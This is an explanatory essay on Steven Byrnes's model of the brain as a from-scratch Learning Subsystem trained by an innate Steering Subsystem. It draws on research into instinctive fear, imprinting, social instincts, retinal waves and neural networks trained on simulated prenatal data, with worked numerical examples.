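Byrnes set out this model in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series of essays about artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can) that works similarly to a brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, an essay in the series last revised in January 2026, Byrnes assigns the cortex, the striatum beneath it and the cerebellum at the back of the head to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes defines the cortex and striatum broadly, to include the hippocampus, which stores memories, and the amygdala, which is involved in fear. Under this definition, the cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain by volume, and the cerebellum about another 10%. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes originally put 96% of the brain in the Learning Subsystem but lowered this to "more than 90%" after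 removing two regions whose roles are less clear, the thalamus and the pallidum.

Much of the Steering Subsystem consists of species-specific rules. For example, a group of cells in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, slowing growth, and reducing fertility and sensitivity to pain. Some rules also depend on a simple running count, which Byrnes distinguishes from learning from scratch. In mice, for example, a connection in the hypothalamus strengthens with each fight the animal wins, making it more aggressive.

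On this account, a squirrel and a person with similar learning algorithms can still learn very different things, because their Steering Subsystems reward different things. Byrnes imagines a squirrel's brainstem rewarding it for burying nuts in autumn and a human brainstem rewarding high social status. In the same way, one program can learn either chess or Go, depending on its rewards and data. Asterisk's essay on the brain describes its writer's related proposal from 2016 that evolution had built many specialised training objectives, each for a different part of the cortex.

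One argument for this division is that the cortex looks broadly similar throughout, although different parts of it handle seeing, speaking and planning. That would make sense if they all ran much the same learning algorithm on different inputs. Another argument is based on granule cells, tiny nerve cells that seem to combine incoming signals at random. An adult's cerebellum contains about 50 billion of them, and it is hard to see how the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information, could specify all their connections. Genetically identical fruit flies also differ in the wiring of a similar structure. A circuit that receives randomly mixed signals can't use them until it learns what they mean.

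Byrnes is confident mainly because years of trying to explain facts about brains and behaviour on the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch have kept producing satisfying explanations and no dead end. This is weaker evidence than the granule cells, since an ingenious person can often find satisfying explanations using a false theory too. Neuroscientists rarely discuss the hypothesis directly. Byrnes expects modellers such as Randall O'Reilly to agree with most of it, and evolutionary psychologists such as Tooby, Cosmides and Steven Pinker to reject it.

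### Why the brain processes its senses twice

Signals from the eyes go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem. Taste signals similarly go to two places. In *Two subsystems*, another essay from the series, Byrnes argues that a good designer would include this duplication, which the neuroscientist David Linden had presented as an example of evolution's clumsy design.

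The reason is the obstacle Turner described. Genes cannot connect the mouse's escape to cells in the visual cortex, because the eventual roles of those cells are unpredictable. The escape has to be triggered by a detector in the superior colliculus, which does not learn from scratch. The visual cortex instead learns patterns that no genome could anticipate. For example, an animal may benefit from recognising the smell of one particular tree, but that tree will not be there for its distant descendants. In fruit flies, likewise, signals about smells go both to a structure that learns and to one that does not.

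The mouse's direct escape circuit bypasses the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes thinks this arrangement suits behaviour that an animal needs from birth or must never get wrong. The inherited connection makes the first response likely without any reward.

### How a person comes to fear spiders

A direct connection explains why someone might jump at the sight of a spider, but not why they would be nervous when a friend says there is one behind them. Like the camper's fear of an unseen snake, this nervousness must involve a learned concept. Byrnes explains it in four steps.

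1. A spider runs across the floor, and a detector in the brainstem fires. The detector responds to simple patterns of shape and movement, so it also fires at centipedes and misses an odd-looking spider that keeps still.
2. The brainstem triggers a reaction, which includes a faster heartbeat. It also turns the person's eyes and head towards the spider and pulls their attention to it, so that the cortex stops daydreaming and represents the spider.
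3. A supervised predictor, probably in or near the amygdala, takes the activity of the cortex as its input and the brainstem's reaction as the correct answer. It strengthens its connections from whatever concepts are active, which are now mostly about the spider.
4. Later, something else activates the concept of a spider, such as a friend's warning. The predictor responds to the concept, and its output sets off the brainstem's reaction, though no spider is in view.

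Byrnes calls this circuit a short-term predictor because, as *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* explains, its output predicts a signal that arrives a fraction of a second later. A simple version multiplies the activity x of each concept by a weight w and adds up the results:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ...

When the brainstem's reaction arrives, each weight changes by

change in w = learning rate × (reaction − prediction) × x.

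Suppose the spider is on an exercise bike in a basement. The person attends to the spider, so the concept of a spider has an activity of 1 and the concept of an exercise bike only 0.2. The learning rate is 0.5, a full reaction counts as 1, and all weights start at 0.

| Event | Spider activity | Bike activity | Prediction | Reaction | Spider weight after | Bike weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
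| Spider on a bike | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Spider on a wall | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Spider in the bath | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Bike in a gym, no spider | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

If a friend's warning now activates the concept of a spider at 0.8, the predictor outputs about 0.7, which is most of a full reaction. What the person learns to fear depends heavily on attention. If they had kept thinking about the bike during the first encounter, with activities of 1 for the bike and 0.2 for the spider, the weights would have been swapped, and they would have learned to fear exercise bikes.

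A reader of Byrnes's work objected that nobody comes to fear exercise bikes in this way, even though a spider on a bike must draw some attention to the bike. Byrnes agreed that the person would learn something about the bike, but thought the effect would usually be too weak to notice and would fade after they saw other bikes without spiders. Byrnes also predicted that a person who found spiders on five bikes in five places would become noticeably nervous around bikes. The simple rule above does not quite imply this, because the concept of a spider already predicts most of the reaction. After the events in the table, a spider on another bike would add only about 0.01 to the bike's weight. The weight would grow much faster if the person was looking at the bike just before the spider appeared, when nothing else predicted the reaction.

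Another difficulty is that a fear of spiders would soon disappear if the brainstem supplied a correct answer of 0 whenever someone thought about spiders and none was there. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem often defers to the predictor, producing the reaction that the predictor's output calls for and sending the same value back as the correct answer. The error is then zero, so the weights stay the same. At other times the brainstem overrides the prediction, perhaps because the person has been frightened for a while and nothing bad has happened. The fear then weakens, as it does for the bike in the last row of the table.

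Supervised learning of fear needs a teacher that can already detect danger, and natural selection built such a detector in the brainstem. The teacher can be crude because it only has to identify the correct answer in hindsight. An electric shock, for example, is enough to show that the animal should have frozen a moment earlier. A person's first response to a spider comes from the detector, while the predictor explains how the fear spreads to cobwebs, photographs and the word "spider", none of which the genes could have specified.

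### Learning which animal is mother

The same arrangement can produce attachment as well as fear. Byrnes uses it in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* to sketch how geese might imprint. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude detector in the gosling's brain fires at anything that looks roughly like a mother. It can't be very selective, since goslings also imprint on boots and boxes. Whenever it fires, a predictor learns to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at.

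After 16 hours, the predictor's learning rate falls to zero. From then on it responds to the particular goose or boot it has learned to recognize, and the Steering Subsystem rewards the gosling for being near whatever activates the predictor. The gosling can then learn by ordinary reinforcement how to keep up with its mother. The genes don't specify what she looks like, only how the gosling learns this and when that learning stops. Byrnes offers this as a plausible exercise and does not claim to have checked it thoroughly against research on geese.

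Byrnes explains small children's fear of strangers in a similar way. An adult's presence makes the brainstem produce fear unless the predictors signal safety. If a stranger stays for a while and plays nicely, the brainstem stops producing fear, and the predictors learn to associate that person with safety. On a later visit, the child is relaxed from the start.

### A proposed route to compassion

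People's reactions to each other's feelings are harder to explain. Suppose an acquaintance makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid. No simple sound pattern distinguishes this remark from a harmless one, so a detector in the brainstem cannot recognise the insult. Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026, substantially revised in May of that year).

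Inherited detectors for other people respond to cues such as faces, voices and touch. When one fires, it triggers what Byrnes calls the "social attention reflex". Earlier versions of the paper called this a flag for "thinking of a conspecific", meaning a member of the same species. Predictors can also trigger the reflex, so it can occur when someone thinks about an absent friend.

Another predictor learns to recognise the person's own feelings. It takes the cortex's concepts of how the body feels as input and is trained to match the actual state of the Steering Subsystem, such as how much pleasure it is registering. This predictor learns only while the person is paying attention to their own body. Otherwise, when a calm person read about a furious character in a novel, the concept of rage would be active in their cortex and the predictor would begin to associate that concept with calm.

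Now suppose someone notices their friend Zoe smiling. The social attention reflex turns their attention away from their own body for a fraction of a second. Their concepts of feelings no longer have to match what they feel themselves and can respond to what they know about Zoe. They have learned from their own life that smiling goes with pleasure, so her smile activates the concept of pleasure. The predictor responds as it would if the pleasure were their own. But because the reflex is active, a circuit in the Steering Subsystem treats the predictor's signal as information about somebody else's pleasure.

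Byrnes suggests that the brain then combines this signal with two others. One represents how far the other person is a friend or an enemy, and the other how important the encounter is. In a simple form,

reward = importance × friendliness × apparent pleasure,

where friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and apparent pleasure is negative for suffering. If importance is 1, friendliness 0.8 and apparent pleasure −0.5, the reward is −0.4, and the person has a reason to help. If friendliness is −0.8, the reward is +0.4, and the person enjoys the other's suffering. The same circuit could therefore produce both compassion and spite. It could also explain why people want others to admire them. The circuit is often most active when someone looks at us or speaks to us, and at those moments they are usually thinking about us, so we are rewarded for their being pleased with us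 in particular.

Pope and Turner proposed that people help others because a crude detector rewards them for seeing smiles. Byrnes's circuit could respond to many more signs of pleasure, including a letter of thanks, because it uses what the cortex has learned about other people's feelings. The genes would still need to specify only a few detectors, some signals about the body and the connections between them.

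In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes treats the division of the brain, the inherited detectors and the predictors as solid. Byrnes feels "pretty good" about the roles of attention and changing learning rates, and about how the brain reads other people's feelings. Byrnes calls the circuit for compassion and spite "much more new and speculative", expects it to be oversimplified at best, and does not know exactly where in the brain most of its parts would be.

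There is little direct evidence for the circuit so far. Rats will release other rats from restraints, but only those they are friendly towards. This fits a circuit that takes friendliness into account, but Byrnes acknowledges that the rats may simply find a happy squeak rewarding. Byrnes has found no clear evidence on whether rats plan to harm rats they dislike. A more direct test would be to find the brainstem's face detector, trace where it sends signals and study each destination.

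One reader objected that if believing a friend is happy feels good, people could make themselves happy by imagining happy friends all day. Byrnes answered that what people know limits what they can think. Someone who knows that Sally is miserable cannot simply decide to think she is happy, although people do sometimes talk themselves into such beliefs. The reader also suspected that people react directly to small changes in each other's faces. Byrnes doubts that this is the main explanation, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. But blind people could have inherited reactions to tones of voice, so their case does not show that learned concepts are necessary.

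### What newborn animals can do

If Byrnes is right, any useful behaviour in a newborn must come from the Steering Subsystem, unless the animal learned it in the womb. John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed something similar in 1991 to explain conflicting results about babies and faces. Soon after birth, babies turn their eyes and heads further to follow a face-like pattern than a scrambled one, but in other tests they showed no preference for faces until about two months of age.

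Morton and Johnson suggested that two processes were involved. Newborns inherit some information about how a face is arranged, and a mechanism mainly outside the cortex uses it to direct their gaze. A second process learns what people look like in detail, but it does not influence where babies look until they are about two months old. The tests disagreed because some measured the first process and others measured the second.

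In this case the detector can help the cortex learn without supplying any correct answers. It keeps faces in view, which gives the cortex more chances to learn about them by prediction. Byrnes thinks brain-like AI may need something similar early in its training, because a learner guided only by curiosity might spend its time looking for patterns in the shapes of clouds.

More recent work on movement also supports a limited role for the newborn's cortex. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex's control of the eyes, face, head and limbs is "absent at birth and slowly emerges over the first postnatal year". They think researchers have often credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces. This fits Byrnes's model, but the cortex might already have useful circuits at birth that do not yet control the muscles.

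The evidence from babies is also difficult to interpret. Flashing lights and bursts of music make babies stick out their tongues, so newborns who do this when an adult does may be showing interest rather than imitating. Many people believe they are imitating, and Byrnes found that claim in two respected books. Even when a behaviour is real, the baby may have learned it. Four-month-olds in one small study seemed to match rounded shapes with the sound "bouba" and spiky ones with "kiki", and one of Byrnes's readers took this as evidence of inherited processing. Byrnes pointed out that even a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds. Perhaps babies learn to associate sharp objects with sharp noises because they find both unpleasant.

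Experiments on animals can test more directly whether a behaviour needs the cortex. Carter, Witt, Kolb and Whishaw reported in 1982 that infant rats without a cortex seemed to suckle normally and grew into healthy adults. Byrnes infers that the rats could also find the nipple. The experiment is good evidence that suckling does not require the cortex. But the rats still had other structures that Byrnes places in the Learning Subsystem, such as the cerebellum and much of the striatum, so the experiment does not show that the Steering Subsystem is enough for suckling.

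The newborn Virginia opossum is harder to explain. It is born after only 11 to 13 days in the womb, so it has had very little time to learn. It then climbs into its mother's pouch and attaches itself to one of her 13 teats, usually while competing with seven or eight siblings. The reader who raised this case expected the brainstem and hypothalamus to produce only fixed movements, such as blinking or sucking, in response to a clear stimulus. Getting past moving siblings to any free teat seemed too complicated for that.

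Byrnes replied that the opossum may not need to plan a route. It could move towards a stronger smell and turn in a random direction when blocked. After watching videos of newborn mice looking for their mother's nipples, Byrnes thought a short program could probably do as well. The suggestion is reasonable, but nobody in the exchange tested it on opossums. The climb is at least as hard to explain for someone who thinks an inherited program in the cortex guides it, because most of a marsupial's cortex forms after birth. The opossum is stronger evidence that the older parts of the brain can do complicated things than it is evidence that Byrnes has divided the brain in the wrong place.

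### Combining several weak biases

The mouse's escape circuit is a strong detector with a fairly fixed response, but inherited biases can also be much weaker. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* (2026) describes a model by the biologists Versace and de Bivort, who drew on chicks, turtles and insects. These animals move about by themselves within hours of hatching and must make choices before they have any experience. Early preferences tend to be weak and easy for experience to change, unlike fixed patterns of action, which tend to be strong and inflexible. In the model, several weak biases can together produce dependable choices.

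A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Suppose a newly hatched chick must choose between a hen and a rock. It has several slight preferences, such as for things that move like an animal and things with a head. Each alone would make it choose the hen 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the preferences act independently, their odds multiply.

| Weak preferences that favour the hen | Odds of choosing the hen | Probability |
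|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

Several weak preferences can therefore combine to produce a reliable first response, without a single strong instinct or a detailed inherited picture of a hen. An experimenter who tested the preferences one at a time would find only weak effects. If two of the preferences depend on the same detector, however, they are not independent, and the combined effect is smaller than the table shows.

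Weak biases also leave more room for learning. If a chick's mother lacks one of the usual features, the chick can still find her by the others and then learn what she looks like. If the chick responded strongly to the missing feature, it might approach the wrong object instead.

Inherited biases can also influence what a chick learns from a single example. In *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain*, Wang, Vasas and colleagues (2025) gave newly hatched chicks an artificial companion of one colour. They then tested, without giving rewards, how the chicks responded to other colours in either the red-to-yellow or the blue-to-green range. An unbiased model did not fit the results, partly because the chicks generalised asymmetrically. How readily they accepted a new colour depended on more than how much it differed from the familiar one. Such a bias affects what a chick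 treats as similar to the companion it meets, without specifying in advance which companion to expect.

### Objections to learning from scratch

A reader asked when the brain "starts". Byrnes suggested looking instead for a program that works like the cortex and begins with useless outputs, but this did not fully satisfy the reader. In a growing brain, activity strengthens some connections, removes others and helps create new ones, so building the network and training it are partly the same process.

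The reader added that the learning rule could carry inherited information into the connections. In an extreme case, the rule's first step could set every connection to its adult value. Such a cortex would technically learn from scratch, because its outputs would be useless at first, but nearly everything it knew would come from the genes. This criticism of the definition is fair, because explaining behaviour depends on how much of the final information comes from the learning rule and how much from the data and training signals. Byrnes thinks that the genes directly supply only a minute fraction of that information, but the definition alone does not guarantee this.

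Another reader suggested a compromise in the discussion of *The “short-term predictor”*. Genes could set some of a predictor's starting weights so that an animal flinches at roughly the right times from birth, and learning could then improve the predictor. Byrnes doubts that any part of the human brain works this way but mentions a possible example in fruit flies, where some of the cells that make predictions seem to receive signals that bypass the random mixing. If Byrnes is wrong about the human brain, "learning from scratch" is not strictly true. But the brain would still need training signals and a separate set of detectors to keep particular instincts stable throughout life.

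A more serious objection is that evolution should have given the visual cortex a head start in detecting edges, since edges have existed for as long as eyes have. Byrnes answered that the random mixing of signals prevents this, because genes cannot prepare the next set of cells for unpredictable inputs. The reader replied that neighbouring cells in the visual cortex receive similar signals, so mixing them at random would change little and genes could still arrange what comes next. Researchers have also found cells that respond to lines at particular angles in the cortex of animals whose eyelids have been closed since before they could see.

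Byrnes asked whether this would still be true without the waves of activity that cross the retina before the eyes open. The reader said that blocking the waves disrupts the visual cortex badly. So the cells may have learned their tuning after all, from signals the animal's own eyes produced before it had seen anything.

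## Learning before birth and the design of the learner

Retinal waves, the bursts of activity that cross the eye before an animal can see, may be a kind of practice. A few cells in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, begin to fire without any light. Their neighbours join in, and the activity spreads until it dies out. If the brain learns from these waves, an animal could open its eyes with a working visual system even though its genes did not specify each connection. Kuo's chick embryos may have practised moving in much the same way.

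An ability can also appear early because the learner's design makes some patterns so easy to find that the learner needs little or no training. Neither explanation requires genes to specify the ability itself. It is less clear that either can explain why an animal acts on what it sees.

### Waves in an eye that cannot yet see

*A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* describes three stages of waves in mice. The first begins about 16 days after conception and lasts until birth. For roughly the next ten days, large, slow waves cross the retina about once a minute. Faster waves then take over until the eyes open at about two weeks. Much of a mouse's "prenatal" visual learning could therefore happen after birth, so the relevant boundary is the start of vision.

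The brain could learn about space from retinal waves because a wave makes neighbouring cells in the retina fire at nearly the same time. If connections strengthen between cells that are active together, neighbouring cells in the retina will come to connect to neighbouring cells in the brain, forming a map of the retina there. *An Evolutionarily Conserved Mechanism for Activity-Dependent Visual Circuit Development* reviews recordings from living mice, which show that a wave in the retina drives a matching wave in the superior colliculus. On Byrnes's account, the superior colliculus contains the detector that makes the mouse flee.

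The front of a wave is also an edge, so waves could teach the brain to detect edges. Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, tested this with artificial patterns that depend on only three numbers:

1. On a grid, a random fraction p of the points can become active.
2. Activity starts at a random place.
3. Another available point becomes active if at least t points within a distance r of it are already active.
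4. The pattern is complete when no more points can join.

They cut 10,000 small patches from such patterns and gave them to an ordinary learning method, which searches for a set of filters whose outputs are as independent of each other as possible. The method produced filters that respond to an edge at a particular place and angle, much like cells in the visual cortex. It produces similar filters from photographs of rocks and trees. It produced no such filters from random noise, or from noise where nearby points tended to match but there were no edges.

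Albert and colleagues call this "innate learning" because the brain would use the same learning method first on its own activity and later on input from the world. However, their patterns were static images, and they accept that chemical signals guide some of the wiring before waves can refine it.

### What happens when the waves change

Researchers often study retinal waves in mice that lack one part of a receptor for acetylcholine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. These mice have about 80% fewer waves in the first week after birth. Tiriac, Bistrong and colleagues (2022) found in *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* that these mice had almost no retinal cells that preferred horizontal motion, though many cells still preferred vertical motion. The loss lasted into adulthood. Raising normal mice in complete darkness, by contrast, made hardly any difference.

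These mice also lack a reflex that makes the eyes follow a scene moving sideways. The reflex depends on the retina's motion-sensitive cells, so the loss of an early perceptual ability seems to have removed a behaviour too. The waves may explain only part of the reflex, because something must also connect the motion-sensitive cells to the eye muscles.

The missing receptor could itself have caused the damage, independently of any change in the waves. When Tiriac and colleagues blocked the receptor in normal retinas with a drug, the cells became less selective for every direction, but the preference for horizontal motion did not disappear. So the mutant mice's problem probably arose during development, though the researchers could not find out how.

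Researchers have even disagreed about whether these mice lack waves. The disagreement arose in a debate about how the inputs from the two eyes, which start out mixed, become separate in the brain. Waves in the two eyes happen at different times, so cells that fire together usually belong to the same eye. Feller (2009), in *Retinal waves are likely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections*, argues that the brain uses this pattern to separate the inputs. The opposing article, *Retinal waves are unlikely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections*, reports strong waves in the mice that were supposed to have none.

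*The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits*, a later review, suggests a way to reconcile these findings. It describes the waves in these mice as weaker and less frequent, with large groups of cells firing almost at once instead of one after another along a clear front. The mice also have coarser visual maps. If their retinas are active but in the wrong pattern, the coarser maps are some evidence that the pattern matters.

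Removing the retinal waves cannot show whether their pattern guides the wiring, because the wiring might need the activity but not the pattern. A better experiment would change the pattern and check whether the wiring changes to match. Ge and colleagues came closer to this in 2021. In the second week after birth, a mouse's waves tend to travel in the direction that a scene moves across the eye when the animal walks forward. When the team disturbed this tendency, cells in the superior colliculus became less selective for direction. In Ruth Williams's *Retinal Activity Prepares Blind Newborn Mice for Vision*, the vision researcher David Berson takes the finding to imply that evolution has built a visual system that can simulate what it will later see. The evidence that the pattern guides the wiring would be stronger if reversing the waves also reversed the cells' preferred direction.

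According to *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map*, neither waves nor visual experience organises the retina's own preferences for lines at particular angles. In the superior colliculus, however, these preferences are abnormal in the mice with disrupted waves. This slightly complicates Byrnes's division of the brain, because he places the superior colliculus in the part that does not learn from scratch. He could reply that activity only adjusts a circuit whose purpose genes have already settled, but a detector that works the first time an animal sees may still have needed training.

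### Transformers with a simulated prenatal life

In animals, the effects of retinal waves are hard to separate from those of genes. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, tried to separate them using artificial networks. They trained small transformers, which are networks where any part of the input can influence any other part from the first layer, on up to 160,000 images from a simulator of retinal waves. The transformers had four to six layers and 23 to 36 million weights. The simulator's settings came from recordings of chick retinas.

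The training used no labels or rewards. The network turned each image into a list of numbers. Training made these lists more alike for images from the same 300-millisecond window, which held three images, and less alike for images from different times. A wave moves only a little in 300 milliseconds, so a good way to make the lists for its successive images similar is to represent what stays the same, such as the angle and outline of the wave's front.

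Pandey and colleagues looked for three features of newborn visual systems:

- **Edges in early layers.** They showed the networks lines at ten angles. After training, the early layers represented lines at similar angles in similar ways.
- **Shapes in later layers.** They showed objects in every combination of four shapes and four colours. Untrained networks grouped the objects by colour, and trained ones by shape.
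- **Wider views in later layers.** In the trained networks, units in later layers responded to larger areas of the image.

The untrained networks had none of these features. Neither did networks trained on the same waves in a scrambled order, so the images alone were not enough. More training images generally made the three features stronger.

The result for shape is less impressive than it sounds. Simulated waves differ in outline, but training on them doesn't reward a network for using colour, so the network might well learn to ignore it. The other two results are harder to dismiss. Together they show that these features can arise from wave-like input without a designer building them in, but they don't show that brains acquire them this way.

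Pandey and colleagues tested only how the networks represented images. The networks had no bodies and no means of choosing or preferring one object over another. Grouping objects by shape better prepares a network to learn what a mother looks like, but doesn't give it any tendency to follow her.

May, Dauphin and Gjorgjieva (2024), in *Pre-training artificial neural networks with spontaneous retinal activity improves motion prediction*, measured how much simulated retinal waves help networks that later learn to predict the next frame of a film. Networks trained on the waves first predicted better from the first frame of a virtual corridor onwards, and then learned faster. Shuffling the weights after the wave training removed this advantage, so the networks had learned more from the waves than a useful overall range of weights. Moving squares worked about as well as realistic waves, which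 suggests that the moving front matters most.

After full training, networks with and without the waves performed about equally well, so the waves' advantage was temporary. That might not matter in engineering, but an early advantage would probably help a newly hatched bird that must find its mother on the first day.

### What the architecture contributes

Pandey and colleagues chose transformers because the most common alternative, the convolutional network, already has some of the structure they wanted to explain. In a convolutional network, each unit receives input from a small patch of the image, and units at different places share the same weights. Suppose a layer has one unit for every point in a 64-by-64 image, and each patch is 5 by 5 points. Ignoring the borders, the number of weights depends on the design as follows.

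| Design of the layer | Different weights to learn |
|---|---|
| Every unit sees the whole image | 16,777,216 |
| Every unit sees only its own patch | 102,400 |
| Every unit sees its own patch, and all share their weights | 25 |

The 25 weights can start at random, so the designer does not specify what an edge looks like. But the network can only detect patterns that fit inside a patch, and once it learns to detect one in the top left corner, it can detect it everywhere. With the first design, the network would have to learn the same edge again at every position.

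Such a network still learns from scratch in Byrnes's sense, as long as its first outputs are useless. However, some untrained convolutional networks contain units that look useful. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek et al., 2021) examined 100 networks with random weights. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces than to other images. Chance alone does not explain this, because the statistical test would pass about one unit in 1,000 by chance, or 43 units, and only half of those would favour faces. The first two layers had hardly any such units.

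In an earlier report from the same group, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) randomly rearranged the weights of a trained network. This destroys what the network has learned about particular images but keeps the overall mix of large and small weights, so "untrained" can mean slightly different things.

Kim and colleagues reported in 2021 that untrained networks also contain units that respond most strongly to a particular number of objects. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes the proposed explanation, which is that these units add up signals from other units, some of which respond more as the number rises and some less. For example, suppose that one unit's activity rises with the number of dots until it levels off at five, while another's stays level until five and then falls. A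 unit that adds these two signals responds most strongly to five dots.

| Dots | Rising unit | Falling unit | Rising + falling | Rising − falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | −4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | −2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

A unit that adds the two signals prefers five dots without being trained to count. But if each connection is equally likely to be positive or negative, only one unit in four will add both. The rest will give their highest value at one dot, at nine, or at both. Real untrained networks show a similar imbalance. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* confirmed that they contain number-selective units, but found that these mostly preferred the smallest or largest numbers, whereas the preferences of nerve cells are more balanced. The units' responses also varied more before training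 than after it.

*Visual number sense for real-world scenes* interprets number units in untrained networks as a sign of an innate mechanism arising from the network's structure. That seems fair if it means only that the signal is available before training. Nothing in the network identifies which units carry the signal. Baek and colleagues found the face units by showing the network images they already knew were faces. The useful units would be in different places in another random network, so Turner's problem also arises in networks that have not learned anything.

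### From seeing to acting

Suppose a detector gives a value d when a certain object is in view, and an animal's tendency to approach the object is w × d. The animal approaches if w is positive, runs away if w is negative, and does nothing if w is zero. Waves and architecture can help produce a good d, but they do not determine w.

In Baier and colleagues' study, one species of deer mouse mostly ran from a dark shape and another mostly froze, so both must have detected it. Narushima and colleagues found that mice reared in the dark also noticed a disc but fled from it less. A fault in the retina's map of motion is unlikely to explain why they fled less, because Tiriac and colleagues found that this map develops normally in the dark.

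A reflex is the simplest way to add a response, but it needs a detector in a predictable place, such as the retina or superior colliculus. The face units in a random network would not work because their locations are unpredictable.

A reward is more flexible than a reflex. If having a face in view is rewarding, a baby can learn to turn towards faces, and can later learn which of its own units indicate that a face is near. But the reward system needs its own way of recognising faces, and the baby would still need a reflex to turn reliably the first time.

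Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, discuss a study in which Dobs and colleagues trained a general vision network on both faces and objects. Part of the network came to specialise in faces, as part of the human brain does. They suggest that the only inductive bias people need for this may be babies' early preference for looking at faces. If so, people can learn sophisticated face perception from experience, and their genes need only provide a simple tendency to look at faces.

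Justin Wood, one of the researchers behind the transformer study, thinks that even social tendencies may not have to be built in. In the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge*, Wood describes virtual fish that learn to reduce their prediction errors. A fish can predict its neighbours more easily if it swims with them, so it learns to stay in the shoal. The fish has no specifically social reward, but its designers did give it a motive by making it act to reduce its errors. Shoaling also has to compete with easier ways of reducing errors, such as resting where nothing happens. And the fish moves aimlessly at first, so this process cannot explain a competent first response.

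### Genes as a source of training data

Learning before birth helps the case that the cortex starts out random, especially as the instructions for this practice can be short. The patterns that Albert and colleagues used depend on three numbers, while the smallest of the transformers had 23 million weights. Real waves and a real learning rule would need more instructions, but probably far fewer than a complete wiring diagram.

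However, a mouse's waves resemble what an animal sees as it walks forward before the mouse has seen anything, so it cannot have learned this resemblance from experience. Lorenz would have attributed it to natural selection. Genes supply the examples the mouse practises on, rather than the judge, as they do in the imaginary songbird.

A mutation in FRMD7, a gene involved in a human disorder of eye movement, may change the behaviour of mice partly by changing the training data. Mice with the mutation lack the usual direction in their retinal waves, the retina's selectivity for horizontal motion, and the reflex that depends on that selectivity. However, Tiriac and colleagues point out that the gene and the waves might instead affect the circuit separately.

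Pandey and colleagues argue instead that if prenatal experience is enough to produce the structure of a newborn visual system, there is no need to give genes a central role in guiding it. Their own control experiment counts against this. When they scrambled the waves, the structure did not appear, so it depended on the order in the data, and in an animal that order comes from a retina that genes helped to build.

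A mouse can also learn from this kind of training data only what the data contains. Waves have edges, smooth motion and perhaps a direction. They might help to build a detector for expanding shapes, since a wave can spread outwards from a point. But they contain no images of hawks, and nothing bad happens to the mouse when a wave spreads, so the mouse can't learn from them to run from an expanding shape.

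## Behaviour inherited in the starting weights

Retinal waves might give a mouse a detector for expanding shapes, but they cannot connect the detector to running. Natural selection can produce that connection. For example, a chance mutation might make the detector's cells grow towards the escape circuit, and the mutation might spread because mice that have it run the first time a hawk dives at them. The inherited connection is like a high starting weight in an artificial agent. A helpful architecture alone does not supply such a weight.

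### The genomic bottleneck

The human genome is too small to list every connection in the adult brain. It has about 3.2 billion base pairs, and each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds 6.4 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. The adult brain has about 86 billion nerve cells and 100 trillion connections (Khan and Venkatesan, 2024, *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*). A full list would have to identify the cell at the far end of each connection. Identifying one cell among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so the list would need about 3.6 million billion bits. That is about 570,000 times what the genome holds, even without recording the strength of each connection.

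Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that the cortex alone would need 100,000 to a million times more information than the genome contains. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, estimate that the gap is at least a millionfold. No plausible correction to these figures would close it.

Smaller circuits are another matter.

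| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| All connections among the 302 nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans* | 90,000 |
| A circuit of 1,000 cells with 100 connections each | 1 million |
| The worm's genome | 200 million |
| The human genome | 6.4 billion |
| All connections in the human brain | 3.6 million billion |

A full list of the connections in the worm's nervous system would fit in its genome about 2,000 times. The human genome is too small to hold such a list for the cortex, but a tenth of it could hold full lists for 640 circuits of 1,000 cells each. The one-tenth figure is a guess at how much of the genome is available, since genes are also needed to build the body. The bottleneck therefore supports the view that most of the cortex's fine wiring is not in the genes, but it does not rule out an inherited escape circuit in the brainstem or a few hundred other complete behaviours.

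Genes can also specify connections by rule instead of listing each one. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Shuvaev and colleagues accept that simple rules like this can build the repeating units of the retina or visual cortex, but doubt that they could encode an ability as specialised as a spider's web-building. They wanted to know whether a short set of rules could specify a network that performs a difficult task.

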